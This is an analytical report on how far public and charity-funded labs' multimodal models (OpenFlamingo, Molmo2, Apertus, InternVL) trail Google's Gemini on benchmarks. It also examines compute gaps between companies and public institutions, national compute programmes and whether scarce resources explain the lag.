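Adding examples widened the gap. OpenFlamingo-9B averaged 92 per cent of Flamingo-9B's score with no examples and 87 per cent with 32. Gao and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, since half of the sequences they sampled from Multimodal C4 contained no more than two images. If they were right, OpenFlamingo had too little training in learning from a series of pictures, which was Flamingo's main strength.

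While the OpenFlamingo team was building its copy of Flamingo, Google presented PaLI in September 2022 and PaLM-E in March 2023. Gemini 1.0 arrived four months after OpenFlamingo's scores. Flamingo had no numbered successors, so the lag in generations can only be estimated. Gemini later averaged five and a half months per generation, and at that rate the sixteen-month lag is about three generations.

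### From LLaVA to Apertus

Later public models did not try to copy a particular Google system. LLaVA, from April 2023, passes the output of a vision encoder through a small connector straight into a language model. This design is simpler than Flamingo's, and many university groups adopted it. The first version of LLaVA could take only one image at a time.

The table compares LLaVA and its successors with Gemini on two measures, an image average and MMMU. The image average is the mean of eleven single-image benchmarks in the comparison by Clark and colleagues. That comparison does not include the original LLaVA or Cambrian-1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 79.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 86.2. On MMMU, these three models scored 79.0, 79.6 and 85.2. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 47.9 on MMMU and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 59.4, according to Google's technical report.

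| Model | Maker | Trained on private models' output? | Image average | MMMU | Nearest Gemini by image average | Nearest Gemini by MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, April 2023 | University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research, Columbia University | Yes, GPT-4 | – | – | – | – |
| Cambrian-1, June 2024 | New York University | In part | – | – | – | – |
| Molmo-72B, September 2024 | Allen Institute for AI (charity-funded), University of Washington | Not from private vision models | 81.2 | 54.1 | 2.5 Pro | 1.0 |
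| InternVL3.5-8B, August 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory (government-backed) | Unclear | 78.2 | 73.4 | 2.5 Flash | Between 1.0 and 2.5 |
| Molmo2-8B, December 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Text only | 81.7 | 53.0 | 2.5 Pro | 1.0 |
| Molmo2-O-7B, December 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Text only | 79.7 | 45.8 | 2.5 Flash | 1.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, October 2026 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (public) | Openly available data only | – | 52.2 | – | 1.0 |

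The two measures produce very different estimates of the lag. By image average, the lag was negative, because Molmo-72B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro six months before Google released the Gemini model. Molmo2-8B reached the same level nine months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about a ninth of Molmo-72B's parameters. By then Google had announced one further generation, Gemini 3.

The same models were far behind on MMMU. Molmo-72B scored in the range of Gemini 1.0 nine months after Google announced that model, Molmo2-8B after 24 months, and Apertus after 34. They were one, four, and six generations behind, respectively. The lag grew because their scores stayed between 52 and 54 while Google kept releasing models.

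Apertus scored 52.2 on MMMU with its thinking mode on and 39.8 with it off, though thinking lowered its score on reading charts from 78.7 to 66.0. The test conditions may also have lowered its MMMU score, since Xu and colleagues measured a score for Qwen3-VL-8B that was 16 points below the published one. But adding 16 points would bring Apertus only to about 68, still well short of what Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored eighteen months earlier. A lag of less than eighteen months is therefore hard to defend on this test.

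InternVL3.5-8B is about as big as Molmo2-8B but scored 20 points more on MMMU, so small size does not explain Molmo2's lower score. Clark and colleagues suggest that Molmo2 had too little training data that combines reasoning with images. InternVL's score puts it between 5 and 20 months behind Google. The Shanghai laboratory that developed InternVL receives government funding, which makes it a public lab under the definition used here, so its result bears on whether public labs lack resources. Clark and colleagues tested only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5, and the larger ones may come closer to Gemini.

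Several of these models also depend on a company's work. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), which presents an open model for European Portuguese, places models that add open image data to a company's language model in a middle group between open-weight and fully open models. Molmo2-8B belongs to this group because it uses Alibaba's Qwen3 as its language model. Molmo2-O-7B uses OLMo, the Allen Institute's own fully open language model, and scores 2 points lower than Molmo2-8B on the image average and 5 points lower on long videos. Those differences roughly measure what the institute gained by using Alibaba's model, although the two language models also differ slightly in size.

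The claim that Molmo2 involved no distillation also needs a qualification. No private model processed images or videos to generate its training data. But for one set of 140,000 questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers from written descriptions of the videos, and human annotators accepted or improved the drafts. This is a limited form of distillation, still far from the practice behind most other open video models, whose developers have private models describe the videos directly. A model trained on those descriptions inherits what they capture and what they omit.

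### Why Epoch's four months measures something else

People discussing open models often cite a much shorter lag than any of these. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

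Epoch AI calculated the gap day by day. For each date, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This condition was generous, because the open model had to beat the closed one in only 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. They also think their method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their strongest models.

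Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reached figures in the same range. They work for SemiAnalysis, a consultancy that sells research on the chip and AI industries. They divided recent history into three eras and argued that the time open models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. In the era of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), open models took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Both times are longer than the 4.25 months that halving would give. Three eras are also few for a trend, especially when the people proposing it chose the eras, models and tests.

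Companies made the leading open-weight models, so neither figure measures how far public labs lag. In April 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's data included Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot and GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Some universities are also listed as makers. Tsinghua University, for example, is listed with Z.ai for GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, but not for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

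Public labs trail both the closed and the open-weight leaders. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still lag behind open-weight ones, and their results confirm it. Google's free Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus by 84.7 to 66.5 on a test of multilingual knowledge. It led even on questions about Switzerland, by 77.8 to 69.8. To estimate how far a public lab is behind the closed frontier, one would have to add this gap to the four months.

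Apertus did score higher where its developers had made a special effort. Even the small Apertus model scored 62.2 in translation from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh with few speakers, compared with 45.5 for Gemma. Measuring the lag on the tests that companies compete over leaves out this kind of work by public labs.

Epoch AI's index also does not report images, sound or video separately, and the tests Cloutier and colleagues used for the agent era cover coding, web research and office tasks. An open model could be four months behind on both the index and these tests and much further behind in multimodal work.

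### The lag by task

The still-image average comes from benchmarks whose questions are mostly about one image at a time. The lag reappears when questions involve several images. On three multi-image benchmarks, Molmo2-8B averaged 56.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached 68.3 eight months earlier and Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.9.

Molmo2 is ahead of Google at pointing, which means answering a question by marking a place in the picture. On Point-Bench, an outside test, Molmo2-8B scored 68.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robots that need this skill, scored 67.1, and people scored 89.1. Clark and colleagues first published higher scores for their model, then lowered them after finding an error in their evaluation.

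Molmo2 also leads at tracking objects through video, where Molmo2-8B scored 65.8 on the ReasonVOS benchmark and Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.6. Molmo2's developers trained it on material from several of the other tracking benchmarks they report, but ReasonVOS does not appear among their sources. This is good evidence that a charity-funded lab can outperform Google on a narrow skill when it collects the right data.

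**Short and long video.** Clark and colleagues divided their video benchmarks into short and long ones.

| Model | Short video | Long video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 69.9 | 64.1 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.0 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 59.4 | 56.2 |

On short videos, Molmo2-8B scored between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, a lag of eight or nine months. Its training data probably explains some of that success, since it includes material from three of the benchmarks, NextQA, PerceptionTest and MotionBench. Molmo2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on two of these and came within half a point on the third. It was about 9 points behind on Tomato and TempCompass, which are not in the list of training data. MVBench is an exception, because it is not on the list either, yet Molmo2 was ahead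 by more than 5 points.

Human judges also saw little difference. Clark and colleagues collected over 105,000 ratings in which people chose between two models' answers about videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,096 points and Molmo2-8B fifth with 1,057. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means people would prefer Gemini's answer to Molmo2-8B's about 56 per cent of the time.

Long videos are much harder for the public and charity-funded models. Molmo2-8B was 10 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the comparison, and 16 behind 2.5 Pro. The lag was therefore at least eight months in December 2025. The comparison includes no older Gemini models, so it doesn't show how much longer the lag was.

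One reason is that Molmo2 receives only a small part of a long video. It takes in at most 384 frames, which at two frames per second covers just over three minutes. Frames from longer videos are spaced further apart, so Molmo2 would receive one frame every 28 seconds from a three-hour film, which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts whole. Clark and colleagues blame a shortage of open training videos longer than ten minutes and limits on their computing power. A short final stage of training on longer inputs raised the smaller Molmo2-4B's score on long videos from 64.4 to 67.4, but made its video descriptions slightly worse.

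**Audio.** Molmo2 works from video frames and subtitles, so it takes in speech only as text. Apertus 1.5 processes sound, but Xu and colleagues compared it with open models from companies, not with Gemini, so their results can be used to calculate its lag behind those companies but not behind Google. On clear English speech, the larger Apertus got 6.2 per cent of words wrong. Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba released in 2024, got 4.2 per cent wrong, so Apertus had still not caught up on this test about two years later.

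Apertus did better on less common material. Of the five models tested, it made the fewest errors in Polish and Ukrainian and on talks of up to 22 minutes, though its smaller version still got 36 per cent of the words in those talks wrong. It was weakest at recognising sounds other than speech. When sorting vocal sounds such as coughs and laughter into six classes, the smaller Apertus was right 16 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while Qwen2-Audio was right 94 per cent.

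**Generated video and interactive worlds.** Google's Veo produces video, and its Genie models produce environments that a user can move around in. None of the general-purpose public models compared here has a counterpart to either. Apertus 1.5 and Molmo2 answer only in text, though Molmo2 can include the coordinates of points. University groups have built specialised video generators and small playable worlds, but it is difficult to establish when, if ever, these matched a given Google model. Generated scenes, unlike answers to questions about a chart, are judged largely by viewers' preferences, which change as the models improve.

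A model that operates a computer through its screen has to read the display, decide what to do and click in the right place. Molmo2's results suggest that clicking accurately need not hold a public lab back. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can complete a fifty-step task, where one early wrong click can ruin the rest. Cloutier and colleagues found catch-up times of five to six months for agents, but their data come from company models and from tests that rely mainly on typed commands, code and text, so these figures don't measure how far public labs trail Google at using a screen.

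## How much computing power does each side have?

The size of the gap depends on which machines one compares. In March 2025, the fastest known AI supercomputer belonged to a company and was about four and a half times as fast as the fastest public one. But academics surveyed in 2024 could typically use only four accelerators at a time, while the largest companies were ordering them by the hundred thousand. Measured in time, the gap between institutions ranges from about one year to nearly nine.

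### How companies overtook universities

Universities used to train many of the models that needed the most computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues used a database of 650 notable machine-learning models to find out who had made the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. Academic labs made about 65 per cent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams consisting only of company researchers made about 81 per cent.

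Besiroglu and colleagues compared each model with others of the same period, so the decline does not simply reflect the growth of models in general. They also left out models that were notable only because many people used them, since companies find it easier to reach millions of users. The 10 per cent figure understates how much academics contributed, because mixed teams from universities and companies have made about a fifth of the large models since 2012.

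The gap was wider among the largest models. Self-supervised models learn from raw data without human labels. When Besiroglu and colleagues wrote, the largest one from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins from 2020. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, but still trained it with less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the largest company model. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. China was a partial exception, because its government-sponsored labs gave researchers unusually generous funding and computing power.

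Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the count to 2025. Of that year's 95 notable models, companies made 87 (91.6 per cent), universities and companies together made five, and a university alone made one. Google made 12, second to OpenAI's 19. The index counts all notable models, including small ones, so its figures don't continue the series by Besiroglu and colleagues. Models can also qualify as notable by being highly cited, and citations take time to accumulate, so later editions may add a few academic models from 2025.

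Ownership of the machines has shifted in the same direction. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that were suitable for training large models and at least 1 per cent as fast as the leader of their day. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which has 200,000 chips and belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Over those six years the public share of total performance fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent, while the companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. (Jointly owned systems account for the rest.)

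The speed of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year and that of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. El Capitan, the fastest public system in the data, reached 22 per cent of the speed of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion.

The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments are usually more open about their machines than companies are, so the true private share is probably higher. However, a university can also use company-owned chips by renting them, if it has the money.

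### What an academic can use

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so its speed is a poor guide to what a university group can use. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip for data centres. Its predecessor, the A100, was more common but is only about a third as fast.

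About 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). Price is one likely reason. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. On university clusters, some respondents waited two or three days for a turn, and 41 per cent could not spread a job over several machines. The survey is more than two years old, and its 50 respondents, recruited through social media and word of mouth, are too few for precise percentages.

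Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such equipment would take to train several models. Using the models' published training recipes, they timed a few steps on different sets of chips and calculated the full training time. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model that its developers had trained in three days on 64 GPUs. Four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of software settings. The 18-day run would use 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the developers' run.

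Training a vision transformer with 325 million parameters, the kind of network many multimodal models use as a vision encoder, would take 14 days on four A100s. Training a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same hardware. An academic with four A100s can therefore train a small component from scratch, but not a language model as large as those in Molmo2-8B or the smaller Apertus.

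Published research suggests a smaller gap. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 5,900 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and this number did not depend strongly on whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. But companies dominated the top of the range when Hao and colleagues measured hardware speed instead of counting GPUs.

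Besiroglu and colleagues found a clearer difference in papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Teams with a company author reported hardware five times as powerful, on average, as that of academic teams, and about 30 per cent of teams with a company author had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. It is unclear how many papers the fivefold figure is based on, because the chart's caption mentions 2,333 but the methods section describes a random sample of 519.

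Conference papers are a poor source of information on frontier models because most papers from company researchers describe much smaller experiments. Academic papers also often omit details about compute. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers, they compared the published number with the first author's own account, and 46 per cent of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. A 2026 position paper, *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, proposes that conferences adopt a standard way of reporting compute.

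### What the thousandfold figure compares

The best-known numbers are the 1,000-fold and 50-fold gaps in the Stanford brief. The first is the ratio of computing power. Klyman and colleagues do not show how they calculated it, but it probably comes from two announcements in the same week of 2024. Princeton said it would buy 300 H100s, and Meta said it would buy 350,000, which is 1,167 times as many.

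This compares one university's new cluster with the purchases of an entire company, which also needs chips to run its products. Other figures in the brief give very different ratios. Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million H100s by the end of 2024, 6,000 times Princeton's number. xAI's cluster for training Grok had 100,000, or 333 times as many as Princeton. But it was only about ten times as large as Switzerland's National Supercomputing Centre, which, according to Klyman and colleagues, has over 10,000 H100s available to academics.

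The 50-fold figure compares the sizes of models. The body of the brief is more careful than its summary and states only that many company models are more than 50 times larger than academic ones. An earlier study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that company models were 29 times larger on average, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*.

Size is not the same as training compute. A common rule of thumb is

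training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model 50 times larger on the same amount of data takes 50 times the compute, and using 50 times the data as well takes 2,500 times the compute. Developers usually increase both, and the research behind Chinchilla, the language model inside Flamingo, recommended raising them in equal proportion. A 50-fold gap in size can therefore mean a thousandfold gap in compute.

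According to the brief, Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

### From a ratio to a number of years

Compute lag is the number of years since the companies had as much computing power as the public labs have now. It depends on R, the ratio of the companies' computing power to the public labs', and on g, the factor by which the companies' computing power grows each year. The companies had 1/gᵗ of their present computing power t years ago, so they were at the public labs' present level when gᵗ = R, which gives a lag of t = ln R / ln g.

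Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap in compute equals a lag of ln(1,000) / ln(5) = 6.91 / 1.61, or about 4.3 years. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a lag of 5.0 years at the low end and 3.9 years at the high end.

That calculation has a flaw, because its two numbers measure different things. The thousandfold ratio compares stocks of chips, while the fivefold growth is in the compute that goes into a single model. The latter grows faster, partly because developers train each model for longer. The growth of the companies' leading supercomputers, 2.7-fold a year, is a better match for a ratio of machines, and it produces a lag of seven years. (Slower growth means a longer lag because the frontier needed more time to grow from the public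 labs' level to its present one.)

The table shows both versions for several values of R. The machines in the first row were running in March 2025. The other rows use chip counts that Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024, including some chips still on order.

| Comparison | R | Lag in years if g = 2.7 | Lag in years if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus and El Capitan | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| xAI's cluster and the Swiss centre | 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
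| Meta's order and the Swiss centre | 35 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| xAI's cluster and Princeton's | 333 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| The Stanford brief's round figure | 1,000 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Microsoft's planned total and Princeton's cluster | 6,000 | 8.8 | 5.4 |

The lag depends more on the choice of public lab than on the growth rate. Replacing Princeton with the Swiss centre in the comparison with xAI cuts the lag by more than two years in either column. The rows with the Swiss centre best show whether public labs could build a competitive model, because a country that wanted one would use its national machine. The Princeton rows are closer to an ordinary research group's situation, but they are still optimistic because a group rarely has a university's whole cluster to itself.

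ProtT5-XXL allows a check that uses training compute on both sides. It was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used for the largest company model, so R was above 100. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. At that rate, the lag was more than 3.3 years.

If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the lag will grow by roughly four months every year. Public machines become 1.9 times as fast each year, an improvement that companies make in about eight months.

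Companies don't devote all their chips to research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an estimate that OpenAI uses 44 per cent of its compute for inference, or running finished models for customers. If only half of a company's chips were available for research, R would halve, but the lag would shrink by only five months if compute grows fivefold a year.

Estimates of training compute are also rough. Epoch AI could only narrow the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ninefold uncertainty shifts the estimated lag by about 1.4 years at the same growth rate.

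### Two training runs on a public machine

Another way to judge a public machine is to calculate how long it would need to train a particular model:

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, a share known as utilisation. The rest is lost mainly to moving data between chips and memory. Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus imply 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, using the 16-bit numbers common in AI training.

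The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Swiss centre's 10,000 H100s would perform 10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, the same run would take about 126 million seconds, or four years.

Training Flamingo took 15 days on 1,536 TPUs. Google's chips of that generation were about as fast as an A100, which Khandelwal and colleagues rate at 310 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, one two-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The Swiss machine could do the same amount of computation in 17 hours.

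The next table repeats the calculation for other equipment. Frontier is an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

| Equipment | Peak speed (16-bit operations per second) | Time for Grok 4's run | Time for Flamingo's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years | 16 years |
| Princeton's 300 H100s | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 133 years | 24 days |
| Swiss centre's 10,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 4 years | 17 hours |
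| Frontier | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 years | 12 hours |
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months | 4 hours |
| Colossus | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 10 weeks | 52 minutes |

These times apply only if one project has the whole machine, nothing breaks and the software runs efficiently on thousands of chips. None of this is realistic at a shared national centre. A lab could save time by training with 8-bit numbers, which modern chips process faster, but it would still need years on most of the public machines.

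Nobody would start a four-year run anyway, because waiting for a better machine would be quicker. At the public sector's usual rate of improvement, a machine bought a year and a half later would be about 2.6 times as fast. It would finish the job in another year and a half, a year before a run started immediately. Pilz and colleagues note that even a 16-month run would exceed the sensible length found in earlier research.

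The computation behind Flamingo, Google's 2022 model, is easier to match (see the Flamingo column). A university with a few hundred modern chips could repeat it in under a month, though it would still need suitable data.

Developers also try out many designs before training a final model. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required. Lee (2025) points out in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* that bigger data centres allow more experiments as well as bigger models. A public lab with barely enough computing power for one run would have to choose its design with far less testing.

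### What public money and gifts have bought

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from government and private providers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in January 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. This figure doesn't show how much computing each team received.

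In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. The centre will run the programme's website, coordinate the organisations that provide computing, and train users, according to MeriTalk. The award should make existing machines easier to use, but it does not fund a large new one.

The pilot programme also had no permanent legal basis as of September 2026. The CREATE AI Act would provide one. Senators from both parties reintroduced the bill earlier that year, after Congress had not passed it in previous attempts. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* lists industry groups among the bill's supporters.

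Shared machines don't automatically reach the researchers with the least computing power of their own. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

**United Kingdom.** The British government spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which consists of the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. A government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics appeared in November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects, and that about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity had been sufficient during the period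 studied, but demand was nearing it as the government gave start-ups more time on the machines.

The evaluation describes the two machines as among the most powerful in the world, citing the November 2025 Top500 ranking, which placed Isambard-AI 11th and Dawn 92nd. A year later they had slipped to 15th and 117th. The Top500 makes public machines look stronger relative to private ones than they are. Pilz and colleagues explain that participation is voluntary, companies have little reason to submit their AI systems, and the test uses more precise arithmetic than AI training needs.

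The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030, or about 1.8 times larger each year for five years. If the companies' best machines continue to improve 2.7-fold a year, they will be over 140 times as fast by then, and Britain will have fallen behind by another factor of seven even if the government keeps its promise in full.

Salmon also reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that British users need 33 to 40 billion hours of H100 time a year. That would require about four million H100s running continuously, nearly a quarter of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. The estimate either includes a lot of unmet demand or is too high.

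**The rest of Europe.** Through a joint body called EuroHPC, the European Union and its partner countries pay for supercomputers and for "AI factories", centres that offer computing time and expert help to start-ups and researchers. In March 2025, all the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues had recorded in the EU, public and private, added up to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 850,000 in the United States. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, had already made more than 10,000 of these chips available to its academics.

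Private donors have also started to pay for academic computing. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori has donated $108.3 million of computing time to universities and non-profit research institutes, according to Observer. The time is on machines belonging to CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, so the gift also brings business to a company that Nvidia partly owns.

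CoreWeave's price for the computing time is not public. At the Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, $108.3 million would rent about 6,700 A100s for a year. That is enough for roughly a hundred training runs the size of Flamingo's, or for 5 per cent of Grok 4's training run. The gift could greatly help academic research, but it would not bring any university close to the frontier.

Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about $2.7 billion a day. The NAIRR operations centre, the first stage of the British programme and the Huang foundation's gift together come to less than one-fifth of one day of that spending, even though they cover several years.

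Comparing the two budgets greatly exaggerates the difference in computing power available for research, because they cover different things. The companies' spending covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and many of those chips run finished products for customers. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier labs. Public programmes mostly fund research time, support staff and training, for people who would otherwise have a handful of GPUs.

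## Does the shortage of resources explain the lag?

Scarce resources explain much of public research's lag in large general-purpose models. Public labs are short of chips, experienced engineers, and certain kinds of training data. But many academics work on questions that do not require a frontier model, and it is hard to say how many of them would choose other questions if they had the resources.

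The claim that scarcity causes the lag depends on four premises:

1. Models become more capable when their developers have more compute, data and skilled staff.
2. Public labs have much less of all three than companies do.
3. Cheaper methods cannot bring a public lab to the same capability soon enough to matter.
4. Public labs would build such models if they had the means.

If all four are true, scarcity is enough to explain the lag. If methods that need fewer resources would work, the lag comes from a failure to use them. If academics would rather do something else, the lag comes from that choice. Public labs certainly have less computing power, by a factor of about five to several thousand depending on the machines compared, but the rest of the argument is uncertain.

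### What more compute buys

Few researchers doubt that extra compute makes models better overall. For example, the largest Flamingo model beat the two smaller ones on questions about photographs. It is less clear that extra compute fixes the particular weaknesses of multimodal models.

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop et al., 2026) measured one such weakness. It replaced some of the words in written exam questions, such as "cards" and "gas tank", with pictures of the same things, and compared each model's score on the two versions. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped the least, by 4.2 points.

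The researchers then plotted this loss against training compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a loss only 2.8 points smaller. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in compute would account for only 8.4 points. But the fitted line explains only a quarter of the variation between models (R² = 0.253). It also covers only open models that do not reason step by step before answering, because developers of other models rarely publish their training compute.

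A small change in the training data helped more. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 117,000 extra examples in which pictures replaced some of the words. The model then lost 16.7 points on the test, down from 23.2. On the fitted line, a developer would need about 200 times the compute for the same improvement. The comparison favors the extra training because its examples used the same kind of swap as the test. Still, a university could afford to try this method.

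Models trained to reason lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba lost 12.4 points, so a model does not have to be very large to do fairly well.

Google has a stake in these results. Google DeepMind helped fund the work and employs most of the team, and Gemini models generated the pictures and selected the questions. When the researchers used an OpenAI model to select the questions instead, Gemini 3 Flash still came first, but its loss rose to 7.7 points. The finding about compute is less suspect, because a company that spends billions on chips gains little from reporting that compute barely helps.

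### Images and captions

The image-text pairs that vision encoders learn from come mostly from the web. Google trained its ALIGN model on 1.8 billion pairs in 2021, and its next collection, WebLI, had 10 billion. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released the largest public collection, LAION-5B, with about 5 billion pairs. Google therefore had about twice as many pairs in 2022, a far smaller advantage than it had in chips.

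Access to public data is less secure, however. LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the field's largest public image collection, in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, so researchers had no official copy for about eight months. The Stanford team could find these links because the collection was open. Google says it filters harmful images out of its own collections, but outsiders cannot check this.

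Google tested what a much larger collection would add in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 100 billion pairs and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion from them. They trained the same vision models on each set for the same total amount, so a model with 1 billion pairs went through them 100 times. The table gives results for the middle-sized model.

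| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories), % correct | 68.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Dollar Street (naming the country where someone photographed a household object), % correct | 36.4 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
| Average over captioning, visual questions and similar tasks, after joining the vision model to a language model | 75.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

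Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on the standard tests, which mostly show Western scenes. It clearly improved results on images from a wider range of countries and on languages with little text online, such as Telugu. The last row matters most for multimodal models, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more data there.

A public lab with LAION-5B would therefore lose little on the usual English-language benchmarks from having fewer image-text pairs. It might lose more with a bigger model, since increasing the data from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs raised the ImageNet score of the largest vision model in the experiment by 4.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the middle-sized one.

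How a lab filters its data also matters. Wang and colleagues tried a common method that uses OpenAI's CLIP to keep only image-text pairs that match well. It improved results on Western tests but worsened them on culturally diverse ones. LAION used CLIP in the same way, so its datasets probably share the weakness.

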